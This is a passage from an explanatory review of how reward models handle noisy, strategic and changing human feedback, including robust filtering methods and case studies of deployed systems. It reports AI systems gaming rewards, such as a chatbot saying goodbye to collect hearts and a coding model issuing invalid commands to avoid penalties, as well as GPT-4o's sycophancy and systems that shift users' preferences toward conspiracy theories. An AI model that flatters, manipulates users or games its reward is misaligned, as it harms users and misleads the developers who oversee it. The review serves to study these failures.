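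The labels alone can't show which group of messages is the safe one, because the pattern of agreement would be the same if every helper became a troll and vice versa. Ilagan assumes that most messages are safe, which is reasonable for a decent chatbot. Preference labels allow no similar assumption if the order of the two answers is random, because each position should win half the time. A developer would need a few trusted labels to tell the honest raters from the dishonest ones.

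Latent class analysis is also risky when raters have different tastes. It assumes that every message has one correct label, so it can't distinguish a troll from someone who sincerely wants the opposite of what most people want. If 20% of raters consistently prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, it would treat the minority as reliable trolls and count their labels as evidence that long answers are better, whereas a filter would only ignore them.

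### Raters who exaggerate

Strategic raters are harder to catch, because their ratings point in the direction of what they really want. One remedy is to make exaggeration unprofitable. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a system that collects ratings every week. Each rater reports a probability that the first of two answers is better, and the system trains on a weighted average of the reports. It later learns from customers which answer they actually preferred, and multiplies each rater's weight by

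1 − α × (average squared error of the rater's reports),

where α now stands for a small step size.

Scoring raters by squared error rewards honest reports. Suppose a rater believes that customers have a 70% chance of preferring the first answer. Reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.3, so a rater who exaggerates expects to lose influence faster.

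The gap in influence between raters grows over time. With five raters and 100 weeks, the recommended step size is about 0.12. A rater with an average squared error of 0.1 keeps 30% of the original weight at the end, and a rater with an error of 0.3 keeps less than 3%. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the more accurate rater finishes with about twelve times as much influence.

Hao and Duan prove that the system's total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most the order of √T. With a plain average of the reports, the excess can grow in proportion to T, because averaging never gives more weight to accurate raters. They find the same problem with the median. Their simulations confirm the mathematics but used randomly generated preferences, so they provide little evidence of how people would respond to the scheme.

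The proof of honesty assumes that raters want as much weight as possible over the whole period. A rater who cares about the trained system instead might build up a good record, then exaggerate a few reports near the end, when losing weight no longer matters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that raters care about the final system and that the developer wants to maximize the raters' average satisfaction.

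An example from the literature shows how a rater can gain by exaggerating when outputs have several qualities. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for explanation, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for explanation. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about explanation. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. The first rater can instead pretend to dislike explanation as much as she likes brevity, and nothing in her labels will look random or malicious. A's total then falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins. Her own satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

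In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, however many labels it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter, ignoring everyone else, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad.

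Their compromise estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the median across raters. Suppose three raters value explanation at 0, 1 and 1. If the first rater claims −1, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.33 but the median stays at 1. The method also allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the system that does best under the least favorable plausible medians. A rater's potential gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater. This guarantee requires that the system can adjust each feature independently. A language model may not be able to do this because, for example, explaining more makes a response less brief.

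Medians protect against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but this means they also ignore strong preferences held by an honest minority. If 40% of raters value explanation at 1 and the rest at 0, the median is 0 and the system learns that explanation doesn't matter.

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about the median because they assume raters have different goals. A rater who wants the system to end up close to her own preference gains little by misreporting when the system uses the median of the reports. In Hao and Duan's game, a rater wants the system to select her report, so she reports whatever she expects the median to be.

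### When an honest group changes its mind

Methods that score raters rely on the assumption that a rater who was unreliable in the past will remain so. A group whose preferences change before everyone else's can therefore lose influence just when its labels are most informative.

Suppose 100 raters all prefer long explanations, and every month ten of them switch permanently to preferring short ones. Each month, the developer removes any rater whose labels mostly contradict a model trained on all the current raters' labels. The first ten to switch are removed because most raters still prefer long explanations. The same happens to each later group, because the labels of those who switched earlier no longer count. After nine months, only ten raters remain, and the reward model still favors long explanations even though 90% of the original raters now prefer short ones. If the developer instead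 readmitted everyone before each check, the model would favor short explanations once more than half the raters had switched, and the filter would then start removing those who had not.

Hao and Duan's weights avoid this problem if customers and raters change at the same time, because a rater who follows the change becomes more accurate than one who doesn't. But the weights penalize a rater who changes before customers do. Suppose customers prefer long explanations 80% of the time, and one of five raters starts to report 20% while the others report 80%. Her expected squared error is 0.52 and theirs is 0.16. After 20 weeks at a step size of 0.12, her weight is 41% of each other rater's. If customers then reverse their preference, she is the only accurate rater, but her weight takes another 20 weeks to equal the others'.

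A developer can soften this by scoring raters separately for each topic, so that a rater whose view of explanations changes keeps their influence on judgments about whether code runs. It would also help to ask trusted raters again before removing a whole group. Or the developer could give every rater a minimum share of the weight, as Saha and Gupta's algorithm does for every option.

Discounting old errors would also help, but it would benefit trolls as much as early adopters. A troll could rate honestly until the old errors counted for little, then start lying again.

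## How can each update be sized when a surprise may be either an error or a change?

Suppose a user has rated a chatbot's answers 7 out of 10 three times in a row, so the learner's estimate is 7. The next three ratings are either 2, 7, 7, because the user hit the wrong key once, or 2, 2, 2, because the user's preference changed. The table compares four update rules by adding up how far the estimate is from the user's true preference after each of these three ratings.

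| Rule | Total after an error (2, 7, 7) | Total after a change (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Move halfway to every rating | 4.375 | 4.375 |
| Ignore ratings more than 3 points from the estimate | 0 | 15 |
| Jump to any such rating | 5 | 0 |
| Hold such a rating until the next one confirms it | 0 | 5 |

Some loss is unavoidable because the first 2 looks the same whether it is an error or a change, so the learner has to adopt the same estimate either way. That estimate's distances to 7 and to 2 add up to at least 5, so no rule can bring the two totals below 5 combined. Jumping and holding both reach this limit. Holding has the lowest average total of the four rules if fewer than half of such surprises are changes, and jumping does if more than half are.

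Real ratings are noisier than this, and a learner rarely knows how often changes occur. Published methods give extreme ratings less weight, estimate the probability of a change, or use information about which preferences are plausible.

### Giving extreme ratings less weight

Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, modify the Kalman filter, whose learning rate ignores the size of the current error. Their weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF) multiplies the log-probability of each rating by a weight, W², which shrinks as the error grows. For a single rating with error e, one version uses

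W² = 1 / (1 + e²/c²),

where the developer chooses c. An error equal to c halves the weight. The filter then proceeds as usual, except that it divides the rating noise s by W². In other words, it assumes that a rating is noisier the more it surprises the learner.

Suppose the learner's uncertainty and drift add up to a variance of 1, s is 1 and c is 2. The ordinary filter has a learning rate of 0.5, so it moves 0.5 points for an error of 1 and 2.5 for an error of 5. WoLF moves 0.44 points for an error of 1, 0.71 for an error of 3, 0.61 for an error of 5 and 0.08 for an error of 50. Beyond an error of about 2.8, a more extreme rating has less influence on WoLF.

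Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that this limits the damage from any single rating. They compare the learner's beliefs after a correct rating and after a corrupted one using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the ordinary filter, the divergence grows without limit as the corrupted rating becomes more extreme. The divergence stays bounded if W is bounded and W² shrinks at least as fast as the rating grows, as in the formula above.

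A second version gives ratings full weight up to a threshold and none beyond it. It behaves like the rule that ignored ratings more than 3 points away and has the same weakness. The threshold depends only on the rating noise, so it doesn't widen as the learner becomes less certain. After a large enough change, the learner would reject every new rating indefinitely.

The gradual version does recover. On the six ratings, with the settings above and drift of 0.5, its totals are 1.0 after an error and 10.5 after a change. It moves 0.6 points at the first rating of 2, 0.8 at the second and 1.0 at the third, because its uncertainty grows with each rating it discounts. The paper lists as a limitation that the filter is not robust to outliers in the process that moves the true value. A sudden change in preferences would be such an outlier.

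None of the experiments used human raters. One tracked a simulated object through 500 runs of 1,000 steps. Its readings had either extreme random noise or a 5% chance of being based on double the object's true position. The weighted filters tracked the object more closely than the ordinary filter and ran at the same speed, while two earlier robust filters took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long. Another experiment trained small neural networks on data where 10% of the target values were random numbers between −50 and 50. Only the weighted filters were both more accurate and faster than online gradient descent.

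### Estimating the probability of a change

A learner can instead respond to a surprise by partly forgetting its earlier evidence. Variational SMiLe, an algorithm from Liakoni and colleagues' work on surprise, first calculates the probability γ that the rating follows a change. It then averages the logarithms of two beliefs, giving weight γ to the belief it would have if it had started afresh with this rating and 1 − γ to its ordinary updated belief. This leaves it with a single belief, whereas the exact calculation would keep a separate one for every possible time of the last change, so the number of beliefs would grow with each rating.

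When the beliefs follow a bell curve, this amounts to giving old evidence less weight. If γ is 0.9, the learner keeps 10% of its old evidence, adds 90% of its initial prior, and then counts the new rating in full. For preference labels on one pair, it multiplies the old counts by 1 − γ. With 18 labels for A followed by one for B, and a 1% chance of a change, γ is 0.09 and the old labels count as 16.4. The predicted chance that the next label favours B rises to 10.3%, compared with 9.5% under ordinary updating and 14.8% under the exact calculation. A single label therefore changes the learner's prediction very little, but the old evidence permanently loses some weight.

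Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, show that many such methods are variations on one design, which they call BONE. A developer using it makes five choices:

- a model that predicts the observations
- a variable that keeps track of change, such as the time since the last change point
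- a rule for how much of the old belief to keep, given that variable
- a method for updating the belief with the new observation
- a method for weighting the possible values of the change variable.

The second choice determines which kinds of change the learner can handle. If it records only the time since the last change, it assumes that old preferences never return. If it instead records whether each past rating is relevant now, it can reuse ratings from an earlier period. But the number of possibilities then doubles with every rating and exceeds a million after 20 ratings, while recording only the time since the last change adds one possibility per rating.

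The paper also proposes a new rule for both gradual and sudden changes. Let ν be the probability, given the new rating, that no sudden change has occurred. If ν is below a threshold, the learner returns to its initial belief. Otherwise it blends the two beliefs:

new mean = ν × old mean + (1 − ν) × initial mean

new variance = ν² × old variance + (1 − ν²) × initial variance.

The learner then updates this belief with the rating. A threshold of 0.5 means the learner resets when a change is the most likely explanation. The table shows how different methods update an estimate of 7 after one rating. The old belief and the rating noise each have a variance of 1. The initial belief has a mean of 5 and a variance of 9, and the learner's prior probability of a change is 5%.

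| Rating | Ordinary Kalman filter | WoLF, c = 2 | Variational SMiLe | New BONE rule, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The methods nearly agree after a rating of 6 but differ by four points after a rating of 2. After the 2, the BONE rule calculates an 89% probability of a change, so it resets. It behaves much like the rule that jumps, and its totals over the six ratings are 5.0 after an error and 0.6 after a change. The probability calculation compares a change only with ordinary noise, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the user hit the wrong key.

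BONE lets a developer replace the usual log-probability with another loss, so it could combine WoLF's weights with a reset. But if the weights discount an extreme rating both when estimating the preference and when looking for a change, the learner may need several extreme ratings before it resets. If they discount it only in the estimate, one wrong key can still trigger a reset, which erases the firm belief the weights were meant to protect. Even a well-designed combination can't bring the combined loss on the six ratings below 5.

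### Waiting for the next rating

A learner that allows for both errors and changes can delay deciding between them without a special rule. In the model of Shinohara and colleagues, when changes and outliers were equally likely, a rating of 90 moved an estimate of 50 to about 67 and raised the learning rate to 0.78. If the next rating is also 90, the estimate moves to about 85, and if it is 50, the estimate returns to about 54. The first rating therefore has most of its effect only after the second indicates whether it was an error or a change.

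Keeping the explanations separate works slightly better than blending them into one belief. After the first 90, the learner gives a 39% probability to a change, 39% to an outlier and 22% to ordinary noise. If another 90 follows, the probability of a change rises to about 98% and the estimate rises to about 89. If a 50 follows, a change becomes very unlikely and the estimate falls to about 52. But every further surprise splits each explanation again, so the learner needs a way to drop the least likely ones.

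Waiting requires a second rating that bears on the same preference and is independent of the first. A user who misreads the scale may mistakenly give two low ratings in a row, and an attacker who knows the rule can submit every false rating twice.

### Asking whether any preference explains the input

The methods so far judge a rating by how far it lies from the current estimate. Bobu and colleagues, whose robot learned little from pushes it couldn't explain, judge an input against every goal the learner can consider. Their robot infers the person's goal, θ, together with a confidence parameter, β, which measures how closely the person's inputs follow that goal. If C(u) is the cost of an input u under the goal θ, the probability of the input is proportional to

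exp(−β × C(u)).

At β = 0 every input is equally likely, so an input provides no information about the goal. As β grows, the person almost always chooses the input with the lowest cost. After each input, the robot updates its belief in every combination of goal and confidence:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ probability of the input given (θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β).

Suppose a robot considers two goals, keeping a cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. The person wants the cup upright, a goal the robot doesn't know about, and twists the robot's hand. The person could also have pushed the hand down, which has a penalty of 0 under the table goal and 1 under the laptop goal, or away from the laptop, which has the opposite penalties. The twist has a penalty of 0.8 under the table goal and 1 under the laptop goal, so neither goal explains it well.

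After the twist, a robot that fixes β at 10 raises its belief in the table goal from 50% to 88%. A robot that starts by considering β = 0 and β = 10 equally likely concludes from the twist that β is 0, and its belief in the table goal stays at 50%. Inferring β also slows learning from clear inputs. A push straight down raises the belief in the table goal to nearly 100% when β is fixed at 10, but to only 80% when the robot infers β. A second push down raises that 80% to 91%.

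Doubling every cost and halving the confidence β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so they can't determine β and the size of the costs separately. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the goal's weights. A reward model has the same ambiguity, because the labels on one pair depend only on β times the reward gap.

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For this case, the researchers compare the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops only slightly, the push was an inefficient way to lower the cup, so lowering it was probably not the aim. The robot then changes its weights by

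−α × p × (change in the known features),

where α is the step size and p is the probability that the known features explain the push. An unexplained push has a p near zero. To calibrate p, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people who had been told which feature to correct.

Twelve other people tested the method by correcting a robot arm carrying a cup. Each person completed four tasks with both this method and an ordinary learner that treats every push as fully explained. The two methods had almost the same regret in the two tasks where the robot knew about the feature that needed correcting. In the other two tasks, where the robot didn't know about the feature, the new method had significantly lower regret. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't report that the robot understood or completed the task significantly better. This is expected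 because ignoring an unexplained push keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people behave, and their own data include a case where the two look alike. The robot's model already included the goal of keeping a cup near the table, and under its cost formula the best demonstration lowered the cup at once. Most people lowered it gradually because that felt more natural. As a result, a single demonstration didn't clearly identify the goal, just as if the goal had been missing from the model, although all 12 demonstrations together did identify it.

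Situational confidence also does little to distinguish a slip from a change of mind. The preference "this user now rates these answers 2" fits a rating of 2 perfectly, whether or not the user meant to give it. The problem is worse with preference labels, because any single label fits some reward gap. A mismatch can appear only across several labels, for example if a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers leave it to future work to handle input from people who change their minds.

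### Steering updates toward plausible preferences

Ignoring poorly explained inputs has a cost when people are merely clumsy, because the robot may then learn nothing from them. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, instead try to make imperfect inputs useful. Their method adds a correction to the ordinary update:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (ordinary update + correction).

A neural network calculates the correction, and the developer trains it before anyone uses the robot. The training relies on a simple condition for an update to be helpful. If e is the distance and direction from the estimate to the true preference, and g is the corrected update, the estimate gets closer to the truth whenever

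α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0.

With a single preference, an update reduces the error only if it points in the right direction and covers less than twice the distance to the truth. If the estimate is 0 and the truth is 1, any step between 0 and 2 reduces the error. A person who pushes the robot too hard might cause a step of 3, which leaves the estimate farther from the truth than before.

The developer supplies a list or distribution of plausible preferences and a model of how people give input. Training repeatedly picks one of these preferences, simulates the ideal input for teaching it, adds noise, and adjusts the network to make the left side of the condition as negative as possible. In the example, if people plausibly want either 1 or −1, the network can learn to add a correction of −2 to the step of 3. The correction can't be larger than the ordinary update, so the network can at most cancel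 or double an update.

Mehta and colleagues tested StROL on 250 simulated drivers interacting with a robot car and 100 simulated people correcting a robot arm. StROL learned more accurately than the alternatives, including a version of Bobu and colleagues' method, when the simulated people behaved roughly in line with its assumptions. When their preferences came from a different distribution, StROL performed about as well as the alternatives.

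In a user study, 12 people taught a robot arm three tasks, one of which lay outside the preferences StROL expected. Averaged over the tasks, participants spent less time correcting the robot with StROL than with either of two existing methods, and the robot ended with lower regret. Some participants using the other methods gave up after a few corrections. The robot started each trial without anything learned in earlier ones, so the study didn't test how StROL handles a preference that changes. The researchers also ran simulations in which people changed their preferences partway through, but the paper doesn't report the results.

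The correction can slow learning when a person's preference is unusual. If a person in the example really does want 3, the same push produces a step of 1, and the robot needs several pushes to learn what one could have taught it. Mehta and colleagues warn that an unlimited correction could prevent people from teaching such preferences at all. They suggest that the robot could estimate how skilled its teacher is and correct skilled teachers less. A reward model could do this for raters with a good record, though that record would be of little use for a rater whose preference had just changed.

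### Adapting to the strength of a preference

Hong, Li and colleagues proposed adaptive preference scaling in 2024. It addresses a different problem from this one, although it sounds similar. It gives each preference label its own scale, τ, and replaces the ordinary loss with −τ log σ(d/τ), plus a term that determines the best value of τ. The gradient with respect to the reward gap, d, then has magnitude 1 − σ(d/τ).

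Suppose a label agrees with a reward gap of 3. Ordinary training, with τ = 1, gives it a gradient of 0.05. At τ = 3 the gradient is 0.27, so training continues to widen the gap, and at τ = 0.5 it is 0.002, so training nearly stops. The method assigns a large τ to clear preferences and a small τ to ambiguous ones. This lets the reward model score a clearly better answer much higher without exaggerating the difference between similar answers.

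The part of the loss that depends on τ is the same for a gap of 3 and a gap of −3, apart from a constant, so a label that contradicts a large gap gets the same scale as one that agrees with it. The scale also doesn't depend on the label's date. The method therefore has no way to distinguish a rater's mistake from a change in preference, or to identify when a preference changed.

### Moving these methods to large reward models

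Only some of these methods have been tested on real human feedback. Bobu and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues had people push robot arms and told them what to teach, which let the researchers check the result but excluded genuine changes of mind. Hong and colleagues used preference labels for language models. Liakoni and colleagues tested Variational SMiLe on simulated sequences, and WoLF was tested on simulated movements, corrupted data tables and a model of the atmosphere. The BONE paper compares methods on forecasting, classification and choosing among actions, in settings with both gradual and abrupt changes.

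The first difficulty in applying WoLF or the BONE rule to a reward model is the memory needed to track uncertainty. A Kalman filter stores uncertainty in a table with one row and one column for every parameter. The networks in WoLF's experiments had 20 hidden units. With ten inputs, a network of that size has 241 parameters, so its table has about 58,000 entries. The table for a reward model with 2 billion parameters would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries.

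A developer could avoid this by freezing most of the reward model and applying the method only to its last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of features. With 4,000 features, the table has 16 million entries, which is manageable. But if raters begin to care about something that none of the frozen features represents, changing the weights won't capture it.

Another obstacle is that the prediction error for a preference label never exceeds 1, which limits how far WoLF's weight can fall. If a developer applied the weight to this error with c = 0.5, it would never fall below 0.2, so it would offer less protection than it does for numerical ratings. A label contradicting a reward gap of 3 would have a gradient of 0.21, and a label agreeing with it would have a gradient of 0.05. The contradicting label would still have more than four times as much influence, compared with twenty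 times in ordinary training. The developer could base the weight on the reward gap instead, as long as the weight shrinks slowly enough that labels can still correct the model.

Resets are harder still because, to reset only what has changed, the learner needs to group labels by what they reveal, for example by topic, rater and qualities such as length. It could then calculate a separate probability of change for each group. Small groups would have few labels, so a change would take a long time to detect, while large groups might combine preferences that change separately. StROL's list of plausible preferences raises a similar problem because a developer can write down two or three likely goals for a robot carrying a cup, but not for everything people ask of a chatbot.

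The easiest method to transfer may be to hold a surprising label until another label confirms it, because this needs no change to the reward model. The developer would set aside labels that contradict a large reward gap, without training on them or counting them as errors, and ask for another judgment on each pair. If 5% of 100,000 labels qualified, this would require 5,000 extra labels. Asking the original rater again later would help reveal slips, and asking other raters would show whether they share the new preference.

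## Should a reward model follow every real change in ratings?

Asking for a second judgment can confirm that a preference has changed, but it can't show that a system should act on the new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Both requests are sincere, so more evidence about what Alice wants now won't settle which one the assistant should follow.

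The decision is even harder if the system helped cause the change. Suppose developers trained Alice's assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

### When changing a person pays better than serving them

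In the standard model of sequential decisions, a system takes an action at each step and a fixed reward function scores it. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times.

Their main example is a system that can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

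| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over ten steps, doing nothing gets a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories gets −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Changing Bob in this way gives a higher total than doing nothing after only three steps. The original Bob would have given the ten steps of conspiracy theories a total of −1,000.

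Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have much the same objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change in only one way, and irreversibly. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run than the unchanged person could.

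Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. Bob's case also goes wrong in a single step if he gives his score afterwards, because he awards 100 for what he saw if it has made him a conspiracy theorist, but only 10 if he was shown nothing and hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles ordinary RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then get a higher rating by persuading or flattering the rater.

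### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions should count. They test the rules on several examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In this example, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one.

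The table shows what each rule recommends if Bob starts in his original state, along with the rule's main weakness.

| What the system maximizes | Shows Bob conspiracy theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores given at the time | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Scores given by the final self | Yes | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Scores given by the initial self | No | Locks in old preferences, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
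| Scores the person would have given without the system | No | Can't improve on how the person would have developed, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Scores given at the time, with no influence on preferences allowed | No | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
| The score for the next step only | No | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Scores given by one chosen self | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
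| An outcome that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction | No | Often permits only inaction |

The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues themselves propose, allows the system to influence people when all their possible selves would welcome it. For example, a tutor could teach a pupil who would be glad of the lessons both before and after them. But the rule forbids any influence that even one possible self would object to, so in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

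A better formula may not exist. Carroll and colleagues describe a second example with the same numbers, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She resents the nudge while she is tired and wants it once she has energy. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike. A reward model trained only on ratings has the same limitation.

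### Objections to the model

One objection is that Bob and Diana have stable preferences, and only their beliefs or energy levels change. Carroll and colleagues agree that a person who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another has hardly changed their preferences. They reply that current methods of learning from ratings can't distinguish changes in preferences from changes in beliefs or energy, and that distinguishing them would itself involve value judgments. Recovering a person's "true" reward function would require either a perfect account of how people err or a perfectly informed and impartial rater.

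Regularly retraining the reward model avoids lock-in if people remain free to change their minds. But Bob the conspiracy theorist would rate conspiracy theories highly each time, so retraining on his new ratings would preserve the system's influence instead of correcting it.

The argument also depends on the scores chosen. If the converted Bob gave conspiracy theories a score of 5 instead of 100, doing nothing would always score higher. The argument therefore works only if scores from two states of mind belong on one scale, which is questionable for happiness but automatic in a system that counts every click equally. Several of the rules also require defining what counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues concede is hard in practice. Their examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real systems would fail.

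### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented failure of this kind involved approval that users gave freely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that separates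 the effect of the ratings from that of the update's other changes, which included how the model used memory and fresher data.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the old or new version, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

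The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see, partly from user feedback, that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing and a trial phase for volunteers. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

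The methods for handling noise probably wouldn't have prevented this. Suppose that 60% of ratings favor a flattering answer over a candid one. Random flips can't explain a majority, so correcting for them would only widen the flattering answer's lead. An outlier filter that removed the labels the model predicted worst would remove the 40% that favored candor. A change detector would find nothing if users had always liked flattery. A learner that followed the ratings more closely would have become sycophantic sooner. The useful warning came from people who were judging something other than user approval.

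### What developers check before feedback changes a model

Several other developers have described limiting the influence of live feedback in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot answers would get a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. They combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted at 0.7 and 0.3, and penalized the chatbot for moving far from its starting point.

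| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so at every turn. According to the paper's summary, hearts rose 28% without loss of helpfulness or safety, but the paper's measurements show that both declined. The increase was only 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

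Across ten versions of a chatbot, the Love reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend checking this score before a release, together with separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since using the score alone would have meant approving the version that kept saying goodbye.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Users' behavior is noisier, so the researchers used it only to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions only to help select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning.

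They also compare two reward models, one trained on conversations from internal testers and the other on conversations from the public. For the twelfth version of the chatbot, the public reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, compared with 43.7% for the internal one. In the live test, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. The researchers now treat a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning, and aim to keep win rates below 65%, a threshold based on experience with a handful of versions.

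Nie and colleagues' data also show why poor predictions of new labels don't prove that preferences have changed. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of test labels from September's batch but only 56–58% from each of the next three batches. After training on all four batches, it correctly predicted 74.2% of September's labels. If the annotators had reversed their preferences, learning the new labels would probably have reduced accuracy on the old ones. The researchers credit their nearly constant annotation guidelines with keeping labels compatible over time, though those guidelines could also keep annotators from reflecting a real change in what users want.

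Every new version then goes through a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each side. The test can catch a reward model that predicts engagement badly, but it can't show whether more engagement is good for users, because engagement is the target. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) has the same problem. It argues that live feedback reduces gaming of the reward because it directly reflects what users prefer. In its A/B tests of a recommender system, training on live feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. Higher watch time doesn't show that users benefit, though, because Bob would also watch more after his conversion.

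Cursor, which makes programming tools, works on a much shorter cycle than Meta. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they release a new version of their coding model as often as every five hours. Before release, each version must show no significant decline on a set of coding tests. In an A/B test, users kept 2.3% more of the model's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

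Composer still gamed the reward. The developers originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Through monitoring, the developers saw the edit rate falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. This is plausible when code visibly fails, but less so when the model flatters users.

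Frequent releases also make slow decline harder to notice. A version that is 0.1% worse than the last would pass almost any test, but a month of such releases, one every five hours, could add up to a 13% loss. Developers can guard against this by comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

Another weakness of thumbs ratings is that few people give them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *DRIFT* that only 1–3% of users do, and that these users often hold extreme opinions. If half of users like an answer, but those who dislike it are three times as likely to click, only 25% of the ratings will be positive. A change in who clicks can therefore look like a change in preferences. *DRIFT* instead uses complaints and corrections within conversations, training the model to prefer a new answer over the one the user complained about.

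### Which preferences should count?

Those who favor current preferences can point out that people have the right to change their minds. On this view, a reward model should forget old ratings quickly. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose a system that learns many ways of behaving in advance, then switches between them according to the user's reactions, such as facial expressions. They acknowledge that the system could learn to game these reactions, and that it corrects each mistake only after the user has experienced it.

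Giving priority to later preferences means collecting ratings after people have seen the consequences of an answer. The learner would treat an immediate thumbs-up as a prediction of the later rating, and learn how reliable that prediction is for each kind of answer. This could reduce flattery if users come to regret being flattered. But it takes longer, misses people who never return, and can reward a system for changing users' preferences before they give the later rating.

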